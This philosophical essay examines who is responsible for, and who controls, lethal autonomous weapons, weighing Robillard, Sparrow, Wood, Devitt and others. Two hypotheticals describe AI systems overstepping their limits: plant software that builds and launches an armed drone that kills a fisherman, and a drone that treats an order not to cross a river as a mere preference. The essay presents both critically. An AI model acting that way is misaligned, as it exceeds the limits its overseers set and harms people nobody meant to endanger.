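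The comparison overlooks that a clerk working through the program by hand might see that the soldiers in Sparrow's example are surrendering and refuse to continue, whereas the software has no such person in it. Robillard could stipulate that the clerks see only numbers and never learn what they are doing, but an army organised like that would be alarming for much the same reason as the robot. The experiment shows that silicon makes no moral difference by itself, but not that an institution with people present at the moment of attack is equivalent to one without them.

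Robillard also has a practical motive. If people think a weapon's behaviour is cut off from human decisions, its designers and commanders may feel no need to ask whether they were at fault. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio made a similar complaint about AI in general in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017). When engineers call a program autonomous, they may mean only that it runs without supervision, but the public hears something closer to free will. Johnson and Verdicchio used the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the accompanying failure to notice the people who shape an AI system at every stage of its design and use. Their point is a good corrective to headlines about robots that decide to kill, but it concerns who is involved rather than who has control.

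Some opponents of these weapons accept much of Robillard's description of a weapon's acts as human acts. *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016) holds that the weapons are best seen as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions, but still objects to them because they replace human agency in war with artificial agency. Sparrow later conceded, in *Robots and respect*, that the strongest argument from respect for the enemy works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a means by which commanders kill, then what respect requires is largely a matter of convention. Sparrow thought even this weaker basis was enough to demand a prohibition.

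### Defences that give up less

Susanne Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, concludes, much as Robillard does, that a targeting decision is not always morally flawed just because an autonomous weapon made it. Arandjelović quotes much of her reasoning in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, which is still more favourable to these weapons. Burri replies to the codifiability objection that the machine does not need to be a subtle moral thinker, because a conscientious commander only has to send it where it can recognise conditions that are sufficient to make an attack permissible. She also points out that proponents of the objection about reasons never explain why the right reason matters in a machine that always makes the right choice.

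These replies rely on a commander's judgement about where to use the weapon, so they do not require every apparent decision by the machine to really be a human one. Burri leaves open whether a weapon with its own goals might suffer if someone thwarted them, and notes that people also hold wrongdoers to account in ways other than making them suffer. Burri concedes to the critics that when a soldier fighting for a just cause faces very little risk, the morally best killing is one in which the soldier feels the weight of the decision.

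Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack Sparrow's middle range more directly. They agree that it exists. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain murdered a toddler, James Bulger, and assuming their parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for the death. But when the Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and armed them, its leader Joseph Kony and his lieutenants were plainly responsible for the killings that followed, because they had given weapons to people who were not competent to use them. Simpson and Müller think the same applies to anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot, whether or not the robot can be said to choose.

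This seems right about Kony, who wanted the killings. It is less obviously right about a commander who mistakenly believes, on good evidence, that a robot is safe. Simpson and Müller compare such cases to engineering. A bridge has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability that it ought to meet, and engineers, inspectors and drivers each have duties connected with it. If the bridge falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, everyone may have done their duty. In their example, a killer robot's tolerance level might allow it to attack one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. Nobody would be to blame for those deaths, although somebody might still owe compensation. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in blame and think it is permissible.

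They justify it by comparing risks. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of being killed, which means 40 expected deaths. A policy that halved everyone's risk would leave 20. Another policy might cut the risk for 19 million people to 1 in 19 million but raise it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. That would leave 11 expected deaths, one in the large group and ten in the small one, but the million could fairly complain that their risk had been raised to make others safer. Robots would be like this policy if they kept one country's soldiers safe by exposing the other country's civilians to more danger. Simpson and Müller compare acceptable robots to a policy that removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the rest. Everyone is safer, though not equally, and expected deaths fall to 10.

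They therefore require that the robots pose less risk to civilians than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. Roboticists disagree about whether robots are likely to meet the first condition. Still, the argument has an advantage over Robillard's because it does not depend on whether a machine really decides anything. People remain responsible for setting and meeting the tolerance level, even if the individual killings are not any person's acts.

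### Human origin and human control

Robillard's conclusion that people act through their weapons can suggest that people also control what the weapons do. Himmelreich's definition of control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) can be used to test this. Under this definition, a person controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if the person gave the order, and in none of them if the person did not.

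Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region, and it mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. The commander did not control whether it bombed those soldiers, since the same order in a similar situation might have led to no bombing. But the commander did control whether people in the region faced a risk of wrongful attack, since keeping the drone on the ground would have avoided that risk. Himmelreich argues that control over this risk is enough to ground part of the commander's responsibility, provided the commander had a real choice about whether to send the drone.

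A landmine shows how limited that kind of control can be. The soldier who buries one in a footpath controls whether people on the path are at risk, but not who steps on it. That might be an enemy soldier the next morning or a farmer ten years later. No one thinks the mine decided to kill the farmer. Its act, if it has one, is fully human in Robillard's sense, yet no human chose the victim. Sparrow criticises mines because nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. Human origin therefore does not imply human control over a particular killing, even for a weapon with no intelligence.

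A trained dog raises a different problem for Robillard, whose definition of an agent puts moral responsibility together with rights or interests. If a handler releases a guard dog at night to attack intruders and it bites a medic, the dog has seen the medic, wanted to attack and chosen whom to bite. It has interests, since people can treat it cruelly, but hardly anyone would call it morally responsible.

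Robillard can reply that the handler has to answer for the bite because the dog is not an agent in the morally relevant sense. That is plausible as a view about responsibility, but it does not follow that the dog made no choice, or that the choice was the handler's. Himmelreich uses the term "merely minimal agents" for things that can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible. Himmelreich assumes that autonomous weapons will be minimal agents and finds that assumption widespread in the literature. If a dog can be such an agent, then the machine that Robillard calls incoherent is possible too. Actual weapons may still be more like mines than dogs. A Harpy, which matches signals against a stored description, is much closer to a mine.

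Other people shape and direct a hired soldier, but that does not settle whether the soldier's acts are theirs. Parents raised the soldier, instructors taught the soldier to shoot, a company paid the wages and an officer gave the orders. If the soldier then murders a prisoner against those orders, the murder does not become the instructors' act because they made the soldier capable of it. Something similar could be true of a machine that had become a genuine agent, as Robillard accepts.

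The officer might share the responsibility, for instance by sending a soldier with a record of killing prisoners, but the soldier would be no less guilty. Himmelreich cites a US Army rule that commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. Such cases count against Sparrow's claim that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. They also explain the appeal of command responsibility, which *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* describes as a frequent answer to the responsibility gap.

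Robillard's argument is harder to apply to a system that learns. Suppose a drone keeps learning between missions and comes to associate groups of people carrying long objects with enemy fighters. It then attacks farm workers carrying hoes. No engineer wrote or predicted that rule. Robillard would have to say either that somebody should have known better or that the attack was an accident.

Calling it an accident seems too generous if the makers knew that the drone would keep learning in ways they could not predict. Burri similarly calls a programmer reckless for hiding a system's unpredictability from its users. Arandjelović objects that if the programmer had reason to expect the harm, it was never unforeseeable in the sense that critics meant. That is a fair criticism of Burri's example, but it supports Robillard's argument, because people can be held responsible for foreseeable harm. Arandjelović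 adds that someone who fires a gun at another person's head cannot predict exactly which parts of the brain the bullet will damage, but can foresee the result perfectly well.

The drone's makers differ somewhat from the gunman. They can foresee that it may learn something wrong, but perhaps not how often or with what consequences, and they may have tested it for a year and found nothing. A commenter on Robillard's blog post argued that the connection between people and outcome becomes very weak when one group teaches a weapon to learn and another sets it to fire based on what it has learned. The commenter added that even if there is no gap in principle, there may be one in practice, because nobody can measure how much each person contributed. Robillard's eight steps don't rule out this practical gap, which may also be the one that matters to a prosecutor or a bereaved family.

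### Many small contributions

Robillard admits that it is difficult to divide responsibility among everyone who contributed to a weapon, but regards this as a familiar problem of collective action. The New York Times essay compares it to the Challenger disaster, the BP oil spill and global poverty. These comparisons make the problem more familiar but no easier to solve. No one has had much success, for example, in tracing the harm of global poverty back to responsible individuals.

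People at different stages of a weapon's life each know only part of what will happen. Suppose an engineer widens the range of signals an anti-radar munition accepts, having been assured that planners never use it near civilian radars. A planner later sends it towards an enemy unit near an airport, having been assured that it ignores civilian radars. Both assurances were once true, and each person had good reason to rely on the one they received. The munition destroys the airport's radar and kills two technicians. The deaths resulted entirely from human decisions, but if responsibility depends on what each person knew or should have known, the engineer and the planner may each have very little of it, and combining their small shares does not by itself create a large one.

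Arguably, the organisation was responsible, since it failed to keep its assurances up to date. Isaac Taylor, in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, finds this kind of answer of limited use. He argues that some philosophical models of group responsibility do not fit cases involving AI, while others fit but do not establish enough responsibility to remove the problems of having no responsible individual. In the airport example, a finding against the air force might bring compensation and better procedures, but the technicians' families might still want to know who killed them. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, is more hopeful and proposes a new understanding of collective responsibility to address the problem.

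Wood (2024) replied that armies do not work the way Taylor describes in practice. Wood argued that in almost all cases, one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the weapon and for everything that follows from it. Wood thinks discussions of responsibility need a clear understanding of how war and military institutions work. Taylor responded in *Responsibility for What?* (2024).

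Wood's argument is strong when applied to the decision to deploy, since somebody ordered the munition towards the airport and there will usually be a record of who. It is harder to accept that this person is responsible for "everything that follows". Robillard would hold the planner responsible only for harm that the planner knew or should have known about, and Himmelreich for imposing a risk. An armed force could adopt Wood's view as a rule, so that whoever orders a launch answers for all its results. Families would then know who was answerable, and officers would have a strong incentive to check assurances for themselves. Sparrow had already considered such a rule and objected that it might punish officers for things they could not control. That objection is weaker if officers know the rule and can refuse to launch, but an officer in battle may have little freedom to refuse.

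The comparison with organisations may also undermine Robillard's starting point. Robillard treats a weapon as either a human institution or an agent, never both, but many philosophers think some institutions are agents. *Group agency and artificial intelligence* tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. If a company can be responsible for a decision that none of its employees would have made alone, then Robillard cannot conclude that a weapon's decisions belong to individual people just because the weapon is an institution in physical form.

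### A weapon that machines design, build and launch

In every case so far, someone meant to make a weapon and someone chose to use it. Suppose instead that a mining company sets up an automated plant on a remote coast and tells the plant's software to keep production going. Thieves start stealing copper. The software designs an armed drone, builds it in the plant's workshop and launches it, and the drone kills a passing fisherman. No one asked for a weapon or knew there was one. Nobody has built such a plant, but the case is a fair test of the claim that a weapon's acts are *always* human acts.

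Robillard could explain the fisherman's death in two ways. If the software is an agent, the killing was its own act, and the claim about human acts is false in this case. If it is not an agent, the killing traces back to the company. Its managers are to blame if they should have realised that giving such an open-ended instruction to such capable software could lead to violence. If they could not have realised this, Robillard must call the death an accident. It would still be human in origin, but only in the way that a landslide from an old quarry is, which is a much weaker claim than "just us" suggests, since no human intended the killing, foresaw it or could have stopped it.

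Sparrow's objection to autonomous weapons also fits this case poorly, because it is addressed to people who might deploy them in a war, and on this coast nobody is at war or has deployed anything. If the software is too simple to choose in any real sense, Sparrow should treat the death as an industrial accident, and the responsibility gap does not apply. If the software belongs in the same middle range as the child soldiers, there is a gap, but the wrong that people committed was to build a plant that could arm itself, which a ban on deploying autonomous weapons would not have covered.

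Simpson and Müller would ask why the authorities licensed the plant. They say governments have a duty to regulate killer robots, and this duty would naturally extend to machines that can produce them. But their scheme assumes that someone has set a tolerance level for the weapon and decided where it may operate, which nobody did for this drone. They also conjecture that makers stop being responsible for a system once it can choose its own ends. The plant's software may not have gone that far, because it chose only the means and was still pursuing the end the company gave it.

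Who is responsible depends on the details of the story. If a defence ministry had told the plant to guard the coast by any means available, most people would hold the ministry responsible for the fisherman's death, however many machines were involved in carrying out the order. If the company had closed 50 years earlier and everyone who worked there was dead, there might be no living person to hold responsible for the first killing. But once the local authorities had found the drone and learned what the plant could do, leaving it switched on would be their decision, and Robillard's test of what they knew and could have done would apply to them if it killed again.

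## Whether limits set before launch count as control

The mining company's plant could arm itself because its owners had told the software what to achieve and set no limits on how. Weapons engineers, by contrast, usually build a machine to do certain tasks under certain conditions. Some of them hold that a machine can be autonomous only at a particular task under stated conditions, never in general. If they are right, nobody could build a fully autonomous weapon, because every weapon works within limits that people chose. But a person can choose a weapon's limits and still be unable to stop it after launch, and specialists disagree about whether that person controls it.

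### Autonomy for a task

The US Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, took the engineers' position in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, writing that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous soldiers or sailors. A year later, Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues published *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*. They called the phrase "autonomous system" a misnomer, since no machine or person can perform competently at every task in every situation. They also distinguished two senses of "autonomous", how well a machine can manage without help and how free it is from anyone's direction. A Harpy, for example, can find a radar without help but cannot decide to look for something else.

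Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy* (2024), argues that machines are autonomous in the same limited way that the economist Herbert Simon thought people were rational. Simon argued that people cannot reason through the full complexity of the world, so they build a simplified model of it and behave rationally within that model. Schraagen adopts the researcher David Kaber's standard for complete autonomy, which requires a machine to survive in its surroundings, work without help and set its own goals. The Phalanx gun meets the first two requirements at sea but cannot choose its goals, so Schraagen calls it "boundedly" autonomous.

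Schraagen separates a weapon's "platform autonomy", the ability to select and engage targets after activation, from "mission autonomy", which covers what the weapon should do and under what constraints. Despite its name, mission autonomy belongs to people, often hundreds of them, who plan the targeting or design and test the weapon. Schraagen concludes that a Harpy and a guided missile differ only in degree, because people programmed the target parameters of both. This conclusion plays down the distinction in the Pentagon's definition between a target that a person chose and one that only fits a type.

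Schraagen's doubts about AI rest on evidence from 2023 and earlier, much of it about self-driving cars, which had received more than $100 billion of investment and been tested mostly in sunny places. That evidence is dated, because driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities. But each service still runs inside an area the company has chosen, so the cars remain a good example of bounded autonomy.

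General AI models are a harder case because the same model can write software, interpret a photograph and plan a journey, although nobody built it specifically for any of those jobs. It still does some things well and others badly, so the engineers' point holds in 2026 as a point about what "autonomous" means, but it is much less reassuring than it was. A machine built for one task could do nothing else, and testers could try it under most of the conditions it would meet. A general model can do far more than any one user asks of it, so its limits have to come largely from instructions and safeguards, which may be incomplete. Schraagen accepts that AI can set its own subgoals but not its top-level goal. The software in the mining plant set only a subgoal, but that subgoal involved an armed drone.

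The Board's comparison with soldiers also doesn't show that limiting what someone is able or allowed to do guarantees control over what they actually do. A soldier who is not fully autonomous in the Board's sense can still disobey orders.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood (2026) argues that people can have "meaningful human control" over a weapon that nobody can supervise or recall. The phrase, which the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013, refers to the demand that people have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's attacks to be responsible for them. Negotiators at the United Nations now use "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Wood regards as a later version of the same idea. Some campaigners think meaningful human control requires control over every individual attack. Wood calls this a ban in disguise and objects that it would also forbid defences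 that intercept missiles without human involvement.

Wood's main example is an office thermostat. Someone sets it to 72°F, and it then turns the heating up and down on its own. The person still controls the temperature, through a device that does what they set it to do. Wood then imagines a thermostat that senses how warm the person feels, learns to do this better and adjusts the room to match. One day a colleague visits who has a medical condition and may fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat cools the room because the person is wearing a thick sweater, and the person can't change this because it accepts new settings only early in the morning. Wood says the thermostat is still under the person's control, and that the person's failure to think of the colleague that morning is a moral one.

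Wood argues that a commander can control a weapon by setting the rules it follows. For example, a weapon might hunt tanks using radar, sound and ground vibrations, and be able to tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The commander could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when farmers are asleep and enemy tanks are still moving. The commander could also require all its sensors to detect a tank before it attacks, or switch off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where even a tank causes little vibration. Hardware also limits the damage a weapon can do, since a drone carrying a single grenade cannot bring down an apartment block.

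Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" when it carries out a decision the commander has already made, such as to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. Wood compares a commander whose weapon hits a bulldozer by mistake to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might also be inside. The soldier took a risk but had control of the grenade. Wood adds that the commander must understand the weapon well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, which excludes weapons that go on learning in the field.

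The opposite is a "will-offloading" system, and Wood's chief example is software that recommends targets for a person to approve. The recommendation comes first and shapes how the person then thinks. If the person simply defers to it, Wood says, they have no meaningful control, even though no strike can happen without them. A commander who launches a weapon that nobody can stop may therefore have more control than an officer who approves every strike. This usefully corrects the idea that a person in the loop is always in control, but one operation can involve both kinds of system. If a hurried commander accepts a plan that software drew up and launches a weapon to carry it out, the weapon is extending a decision that the commander never really made.

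Wood's idea of control also allows for negligence. Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with criminal negligence, since people control their tools even though they never fully control outcomes. A rule requiring meaningful human control would therefore not forbid blind firing, and civilians would have to be protected by other rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. Wood accepts this, but many of those who asked for human control wanted it because of the outcomes.

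The argument also assumes that states, companies and researchers are at least trying to obey the law. Wood defends this assumption by saying that otherwise no rules would matter and discussing control would be pointless. This overlooks the many well-meaning people who are under pressure. A commander may intend to obey the law and still double the search area after three missions in which the weapon found nothing. Wood shows that commanders can set tight limits, but a rule on human control would also have to make them likely to do so.

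### Tracking and tracing

Wood is partly answering Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers who proposed two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These can include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank. The tracing condition requires that someone can trace what the system does to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it.

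A Harpy can meet the tracing condition if a well-trained commander launches it. The tracking condition is harder to meet, because a school bus beside the radar is a strong reason not to attack and the Harpy cannot detect it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail this condition because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to everything morally relevant around them. Wood replies that the law does not require weapons to follow reasons. Grenades do not follow reasons, and neither do thermostats, which people can still control.

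A small change to the thermostat story makes this reply less convincing. Suppose nobody forgot anything, but the colleague arrives at noon without warning. The person in the office would turn up the heating at once, but cannot change the setting until tomorrow. It would be strange to say that the temperature is under control. A commander who hears about the school bus after launch is in much the same position. Wood could answer that the commander still controlled the weapon when it mattered, and that every tool carries some risk of an unwanted result. That may be true, but the commander still cannot act on the news about the bus.

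The tracking condition may be too strict if it applies to the weapon alone, regardless of its surroundings. On an empty coast where every radar is military, a Harpy does what a well-informed commander would want, even though it responds only to radar signals. Limits set before launch can therefore help meet the tracking condition, as long as nothing relevant changes before the strike.

### Deciding in advance, on paper

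In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand when an operation will move too fast for people to think or too slowly for them to keep paying attention. They would write it down in a signed "advance control directive" covering any period when nobody can intervene in what the weapon does. The idea is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide for themselves.

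Before signing the directive, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulations would slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones so that a person could follow them. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions it may carry out, the laws that apply, the commander's aims, and how much risk the commander will accept. It would also set out who is responsible for which functions, the safety procedures, what to do with a damaged vehicle, and what records the system must keep.

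The directive partly answers the worry about good faith, because investigators could read it afterwards and see what the commander knew and accepted. Devitt also borrows the idea of informed consent. Just as a patient's directive carries less weight if the doctors left out important facts, a commander who is told only part of the truth about a weapon cannot take full moral responsibility for using it.

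Devitt acknowledges a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, though they have been of some use, for instance to people with dementia and to elderly patients in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and few conversations beforehand cover what actually happens in enough depth. Devitt hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, since people can restrict them to a few functions and they will not change their minds.

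Perhaps they will, but this comparison overlooks that a doctor, and often a relative, is at the bedside and can see when the patient's situation is not the one the directive describes. Nobody is in that position when a Harpy follows a directive. A badly written medical directive also affects the patient who wrote it, while most of the people a weapon's directive could harm had no part in writing it.

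### Orders that leave the means open

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, use Devitt's phrase differently. Devitt would have commanders authorise particular actions for a range of scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to instruct a machine as they would a trusted subordinate, stating the aim and the limits but leaving the means open. Armies call this practice mission command. They argue that constant supervision wastes the advantages of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

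They illustrate this with an invented story about a driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander gives it spoken orders to put concealment before speed, and to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the expected journey time. The vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3%. Then it meets a fallen tree. The only acceptable way round adds 7%, so it sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news partway through and approves the detour.

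Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, of the kind they would expect from a human subordinate, but it is an awkward example of control. The 5% limit gave the commander a say in any large change of plan, but it stopped doing so when the link failed, and without a link, limits set in advance are the only control. That does little harm in an ambulance. But suppose a drone has orders to destroy a convoy and not to cross a river. The convoy crosses, the link fails, and the drone's software infers that its commander cares more about the convoy than about the river, so it treats the order not to cross as a preference instead of a limit.

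A designer could prevent this by making some limits, such as the river, absolute and leaving others, such as journey time, open to judgement. Hepworth and colleagues say that the machine should act within certified bounds, but their story does not make clear whether the 5% was one of them. Schraagen is stricter, and treats any sign that a weapon is setting its own goals, or behaving in ways nobody programmed, as a reason not to use it. The disagreement matters more as AI improves, because a machine that can interpret a commander's intention can also use that ability to justify exceeding a limit.

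### An invented calculation

A hypothetical example illustrates how much limits can achieve. Suppose a commander sends drones to find and destroy enemy trucks in an area that also contains 200 civilian vehicles. The drones inspect each vehicle once, with a 0.5% chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a target and attacking it. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 200 × 0.005, or one. If the commander shrinks the area so that it contains only 50 civilian vehicles, the expected number falls to 50 × 0.005, or 0.25. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack falls from about 63% to about 22%.

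The commander has not touched the software, and nobody will approve any of the attacks, but the expected harm is a quarter of what it was. This supports Wood, and it is also an example of Himmelreich's point that a commander can control a risk without controlling who gets hurt. Yet the improvement depends on the other numbers staying as they were:

| Situation | Civilian vehicles | Chance of mistaking each one | Expected wrongful attacks |
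|---|---|---|---|
| Original search area | 200 | 0.5% | 1 |
| Smaller area | 50 | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Smaller area, but the true error rate is 2% | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Smaller area, but it is market day | 200 | 0.5% | 1 |

The error rate is the hardest number to know. By a common rule of thumb in statistics, testers who see no errors in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a figure of 0.5%, they would need roughly 600 faultless trials in conditions like those where the drones will fly. The software's own confidence score can't replace these trials. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. That figure describes how well the object fits the sensor's model, so the object might still be a cardboard cut-out.

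Mistakes may also happen all at once. Devitt mentions fog that makes a sensor mistake every vehicle for a truck. Suppose the chance of such fog is 0.5% and the drones otherwise make no mistakes. The expected number of wrongful attacks in the original area is still one, but it now comes from a 1-in-200 chance that the drones attack all 200 civilian vehicles. A commander might reasonably refuse that risk even if they would accept the risk of a single mistake.

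The number of vehicles also changes, so a count made at dawn may be badly wrong by noon. Boulanin and colleagues point out that an attack's lawfulness depends on whether the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain valid after the attack begins. A longer search also gives the drones more chances to make a mistake. If they inspect each of the 50 vehicles four times, with a fresh chance of error each time, the expected number of wrongful attacks is back to about one.

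The error rate from last month's tests would also change as the enemy adapted, because it describes an enemy who had not yet seen the drones at work. Once enemy drivers had worked out where the drones search, they could keep their trucks elsewhere or park them among similar-looking civilian vehicles. They could also put out decoys to use up the drones' munitions.

Even an accurate figure of 0.25 would not show that the attack was lawful. The figure leaves out civilians near a real enemy truck when a drone hits it. Boulanin and colleagues also note that nobody can set the balance between civilian harm and military advantage in numbers. The calculation can show that one plan is less dangerous than another, but a person has to judge whether even the safer one is acceptable.

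### Targets that appear after launch

The commander in that example did not know which trucks the drones would find. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, think control at the planning stage is of little use for such targets of opportunity, which turn up during the mission. It can work to some extent for a target that planners know about and can locate beforehand, such as a bridge. If a weapon circles for hours, the conditions that justified its launch may no longer hold when it attacks. The state still has a duty of care towards civilians at that point, but none of its agents can act on it.

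Schraagen answers a similar objection from the philosopher Linda Eggert, who argues that human control before activation hardly shows that no control is needed afterwards. Schraagen sees no reason to want control over a Harpy after launch unless one distrusts its target criteria or its testing, and says that a weapon that selects targets its users did not intend "would not have been tested properly". This is a fair reply to someone who fears that the Harpy will malfunction. But a Harpy that works perfectly can still dive into the right type of radar after the school bus has arrived, because testing can show that a weapon follows its instructions but not that they still suit the situation.

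For moving and emerging targets, Schraagen also cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who would replace human control with human certification. Rigorous tests would have to prove that the weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances and has safeguards against cyberattack. This may be the better reply, because soldiers also make mistakes about targets that suddenly appear, often while tired and short of time. But anyone who accepts it is arguing that a good enough weapon can be relied on without control over each attack, and no longer claims that limits set before launch amount to control over such targets.

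Another reply is to control the place as well as the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues list this as one of three kinds of measure, along with limits on the weapon and the ability to supervise it and step in. An armed force might use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep them out during the operation. New targets may still appear, but they will be military ones. This works at sea or along a fortified front if the force can keep civilians away.

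Amoroso and Tamburrini would object even then. They propose five levels of human control, ranging from a person selecting the target and starting the attack to a program doing both based on goals set at the planning stage. They think people should normally choose the targets, though software may suggest them. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. A gun that defends a ship might need only a supervisor with a veto, and in a desert or on the high seas a program might select the target if a person approved the attack. They never allow the last level, where people have no role after planning, so they would reject a Harpy even on an empty coast.

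Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to approve attacks on human or crewed targets, even in a desert, partly so that someone can check for soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Keeping civilians out of the area or searching a smaller one does not protect a tank crew that climbs out with its hands up, because the crew was a lawful target until that moment. This problem does not arise when the target is an incoming missile or an unmanned radar, so the case for letting preset limits replace human intervention is much stronger for attacks on objects than for attacks on people.

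Miller (2025) would also prohibit any weapon that nobody can override, despite agreeing that control is a matter of degree. Miller would even consider weapons that learn, for instance if they cannot learn during a mission and operate among trenches that civilians left long ago. But Miller finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override. There are some practical reasons to do so. Schraagen mentions operations under water or in radio silence, and Hepworth and colleagues stress that an enemy can jam the link. A designer could make a drone hold its fire whenever it loses contact, so that somebody can always stop an attack, but the enemy could then protect its tanks by switching on a jammer.

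## Why armed forces are said never to field what they cannot control

A force that removes the override from a drone, so that a jammer cannot protect the enemy's tanks, has chosen to give up some control. Some specialists doubt that any armed force would go much further, because armies exist to use violence on orders and have little use for a weapon that might not follow them. Their argument has two premises:

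1. Armed forces field only weapons whose risk they accept.
2. A weapon free of human involvement poses a risk they would not accept.

If both are true, no armed force will field such a weapon, even if engineers could build one tomorrow.

Kate Conroy, who proposed the advance control directive under the name Devitt, gave a short version of the argument at the Red Cross conference in October 2024. Conroy said the horror of autonomous weapons comes from three fears: that machines will have their own ideas about whom to harm, that humans will have no part in the decision, and that machines will know too little to decide well. To the first, Conroy replied that no organisation wants uncontrollable weapons and that responsible militaries already have ways of keeping new weapons within the law. To the second, Conroy replied that the law requires commanders to know enough about a weapon to answer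 for it. Conroy was less reassuring about the third, warning that systems based on machine learning can be very unreliable and that armed forces should not believe the defence industry's marketing. Conroy also did not equate control with safety, saying that some of the worst harm to civilians in current wars came from people who planned it carefully and got what they intended.

France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, supported the French government's decision to renounce lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its *Opinion on the integration of autonomy into lethal weapon systems* (2021) defines these as systems that can change their own rules of operation, go beyond the limits set for them, and act without any assessment of the situation by human commanders. The committee argued that such weapons would break the chain of command, take away the government's constitutional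 freedom to direct its forces, give no assurance of compliance with the law of war, and violate soldiers' ethics. It also feared an "identity crisis or cohesion meltdown" in the ranks.

The committee's refusal is narrower than it may seem, because the committee accepts "partially autonomous" weapons, which commanders assign to identify and attack targets within limits of time and space. A Harpy could apparently qualify if a French commander had assessed the valley first, so the committee doesn't object to engagement autonomy in general. Even the weapon it rejects would lack whole-life autonomy, because people would have written its software, including, as the committee notes, "the rules that authorise the system to disregard those rules".

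### Why losing control is costly

Apart from ethics, generals have practical reasons to fear a weapon they cannot control. A machine that chose its own missions might break a ceasefire, give away a planned ambush, or destroy a bridge that the army needed the next morning. The French committee's guidelines are meant to prevent this even with partially autonomous weapons. Under them, only the chain of command may change a mission's targets or cancel it, and one weapon may not give another a mission that departs from the original limits. Even in an emergency, commanders must approve any new limits themselves.

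Personal liability also gives officers a good reason to refuse a weapon whose behavior they cannot predict. French soldiers may lawfully kill enemies in combat, but the penal code punishes war crimes, and both the leaders who give the orders and the people who carry them out can be liable. The reason is stronger if officers expect an investigation and think a court would blame them rather than call the incident a malfunction.

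Fear of hitting one's own side may be the most dependable restraint, because it affects even a force that does not care about the law. In June 2026, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that cutting safeguards on autonomous weapons risked friendly fire as well as harm to civilians. After such an incident, an allied country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego added that an adversary could try to cause an incident for this purpose by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded hastily. But a force can avoid much of the danger to its own soldiers by keeping them out of the area, which does not protect the people who live there.

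Mission command seems at first to count against the argument, since armies that practise it routinely give up control over details. Leaders set a threshold for risk, let subordinates choose the means, and trust them to show "disciplined initiative", as Hepworth and colleagues describe it. The idea goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command, although member armies apply it quite differently.

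Armies can delegate in this way because they have grounds for trust. Australian doctrine, on which Hepworth and colleagues draw, bases that trust on competence at the assigned task and a shared understanding of the problem. A colonel can ask a lieutenant to explain the plan, has probably seen the lieutenant work under pressure, and can punish disobedience. For a machine, most of this assurance must come from test results and past missions. Hepworth and colleagues rate several principles of mission command as only partly applicable to machines, depending on the context. Mission command thus gives officers a reason to refuse a weapon they do not trust, but it also lets them accept one once they do. After fifty missions without a mistake, they may trust a machine about as much as they trust a lieutenant, whether or not fifty missions are enough to justify it.

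### The review under Directive 3000.09

Armed forces use tests and approvals to address these worries. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review for some autonomous weapons, in addition to the testing and legal checks that all weapons undergo. The steps below come from the 2023 text, which President Trump ordered the department to update in June 2026.

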